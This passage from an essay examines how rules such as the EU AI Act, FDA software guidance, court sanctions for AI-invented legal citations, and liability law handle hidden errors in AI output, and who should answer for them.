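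Three other articles relate more directly to hidden errors, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Those systems include many used in hiring, education and policing, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The articles would not normally cover an ordinary chatbot that someone uses to look up a fact.

Article 13 requires suppliers to give professional users instructions that include the system's accuracy, the circumstances known to affect it and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying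 on the output". For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell the supplier and the authorities about serious incidents. Suppliers have a separate duty to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Together these duties could create the pooled records that individual users lack.

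Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The first high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amending law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't change the wording of the three articles, but it will let the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where other product laws already give equal protection. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

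The amending law also strengthened the original supplier's duty to share information. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must tell that company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes", unless the supplier has clearly specified that nobody is to use its system in that way.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act's mention of automation bias may achieve little. The Act makes suppliers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the bias also depends on workload, training and other conditions that suppliers don't control. Proving that a particular overseer was biased rather than simply mistaken is also hard. Awareness is a weak protection anyway, since the physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse with flawed advice. A regulator could avoid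 having to prove bias by asking for a measured result, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch.

### American rules on medical software

In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations from regulation as a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration cited automation bias as a reason for excluding software for urgent decisions from this exemption, because doctors in a hurry have little time to consider other information. The agency relaxed some of the guidance's other limits in January 2026.

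The exemption treats a doctor's opportunity to check as a substitute for the regulator's own check. That is reasonable if the doctor can tell from the stated basis whether the recommendation is wrong, but it offers little protection if the stated basis is plausible but false.

For software that the FDA does regulate, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. Like Wald's test, this requires someone to decide in advance what would count as a worse result.

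### Courts and invented cases

Courts are now the best place to see how rules about hidden errors work. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York filed a document citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

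Damien Charlotin's database is limited to cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It listed 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,184 by 12 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software company. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) counts 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK by early September.

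These figures cover only the false citations that courts have caught, so they would rise if judges became more alert, even if lawyers became no more careless. They are also a poor guide to the risk per filing, because nobody knows how many filings were written with the help of AI. The totals might be even higher without sanctions, so their rise does not show that sanctions have failed.

Courts generally punish people for failing to check AI's output rather than for using AI. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer whose brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had AI review the brief three times but never checked the citations himself. After the court challenged him, he filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026 the judge found bad faith and entered judgment against his client. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59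 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem. Penalties of this kind are unusual. Legal Reader reports that similar errors have led to anything from a warning to suspension, and that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who may not have known that chatbots invent cases.

Some court rules now require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new rule in one American state that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who put false citations before a court could face referral to their regulator or contempt proceedings. The checks need to go back to the original decisions, because specialised legal research tools can also produce false information. UNC Law Library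 cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

This kind of enforcement works unusually well against invented cases, because anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists, and the opposing side has every reason to look. Goldberg's conditions therefore hold fairly well for a judge who assumes that somebody would have pointed out a fake. They hold less well when a brief misdescribes a real case, because someone has to read the decision to find the mistake. Of 3,609 errors in an analysis that Legal Reader reports, 53% were invented citations and 26% were misrepresentations of real cases. Misrepresentations are harder to spot, so their true share is probably larger.

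In the legal system, opposing lawyers look for mistakes in each other's work, but most AI outputs have no opponent to check them. Hospitals and regulators, for example, would have to create a similar role for medical records.

### Whether oversight rules make faulty systems look safe

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms and found that they commonly relied on people to catch mistakes, which research suggests they do badly. Green concluded that the policies give a false sense of security. They make it acceptable to adopt a flawed system because a person is watching it, and they let agencies and vendors blame that person when it fails.

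Lumbroso argues that if the only rule for AI agents is that a person must approve each output, someone who understands nothing about the outputs can satisfy it. He cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges could depart from what a risk score suggested and used this discretion differently for defendants of different races with the same score. Nobody had required the judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern was discovered only when economists later analysed many cases together.

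Later evidence mostly supports Green's factual claim. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair. Discrimination is typically hard to see because each rejection can look reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only across many of them.

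One reply is that oversight fails because organisations do it badly. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct and the right intentions. A nurse who must approve an output every ten seconds lacks several of these, and a rule could require her employer to provide them. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that overseers justify important decisions in their own words and that high-risk actions be checked independently. Lumbroso proposes recording, for each important decision, what would have changed it. A doctor might record that she compared the drug in an AI-written note with the prescription she had issued and would have corrected any difference. An auditor could then compare the two documents. Lumbroso illustrates his proposal but offers no controlled evidence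 that it reduces errors.

These replies work best when the overseer has something to compare with the output. A loan officer can't tell from one application that an AI discriminates, however much time or authority she has, so she needs the pooled results of many applications.

Green takes this into account in his remedy, which would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the agency's case. This process could be slow, and it could keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would assist. An agency could reduce these drawbacks by comparing the system's error rate with the staff's current one rather than with perfection.

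Evidence of how well reviewers catch errors need not be expensive. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could plant errors in a sample of AI-written notes, as long as it removed them before the notes reached the record. If staff caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the hospital could estimate that its reviewers miss about 60% of such errors, though the small sample would make that estimate uncertain. It could then decide whether the AI scribe was accurate enough to use with those reviewers. Reviewers would also encounter errors more often, which may help keep them watchful.

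Green's objection is therefore strong against rules that only require a person to be present, and weaker against rules that require proof of what that person catches. The AI Act falls between the two. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't specify how many errors they must catch.

### Who should answer for a hidden error

Blaming people for errors they couldn't have found seems unfair, and also pointless, since it can't make them find the next one. A sensible principle is to hold each party responsible for the errors it was best placed to prevent. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a version of this, arguing that the costs of accidents should fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply.

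Users should be responsible for errors they could reasonably have caught by checking. A doctor who signs a note about a patient she has just seen, or a lawyer who cites a case without looking it up, shouldn't be excused because the error looked like correct output. But a colleague who reads the doctor's note a year later shouldn't be blamed for believing it. Users should also be responsible for ignoring their doubts or failing to pass them on.

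Employers should be responsible for faults that appear only across many uses, and for the conditions in which their staff work. An employer that gives a doctor 30 seconds to approve each note has in effect decided that she will not check it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The employer should not be able to use the doctor's signature to shift the blame to her.

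Organisations that put AI in front of the public have a similar duty. In the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although another page on its website had the correct rule. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong.

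Developers can see patterns across all their customers, know when they have changed a system, and can run tests that no customer could afford. They should answer for faults that such tests would have revealed and for failing to disclose faults they know about. A new EU directive on product liability makes some of this enforceable. It treats software as a product and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person has shown that it is likely. This helps people harmed by a system nobody can fully explain. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but generally not purely financial losses. A separate proposal on liability for AI would have made some other claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

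One party's failure needn't excuse another's. If the account the police inspectorate heard is right, whoever searched for Maccabi Tel Aviv's last match in the UK could have found a reliable fixture list in a few minutes. West Midlands Police could have checked the claim before sending the report. Microsoft could not have known that one search among millions would end up in a police report, but it was in a much better position than the force to measure how often Copilot invents events.
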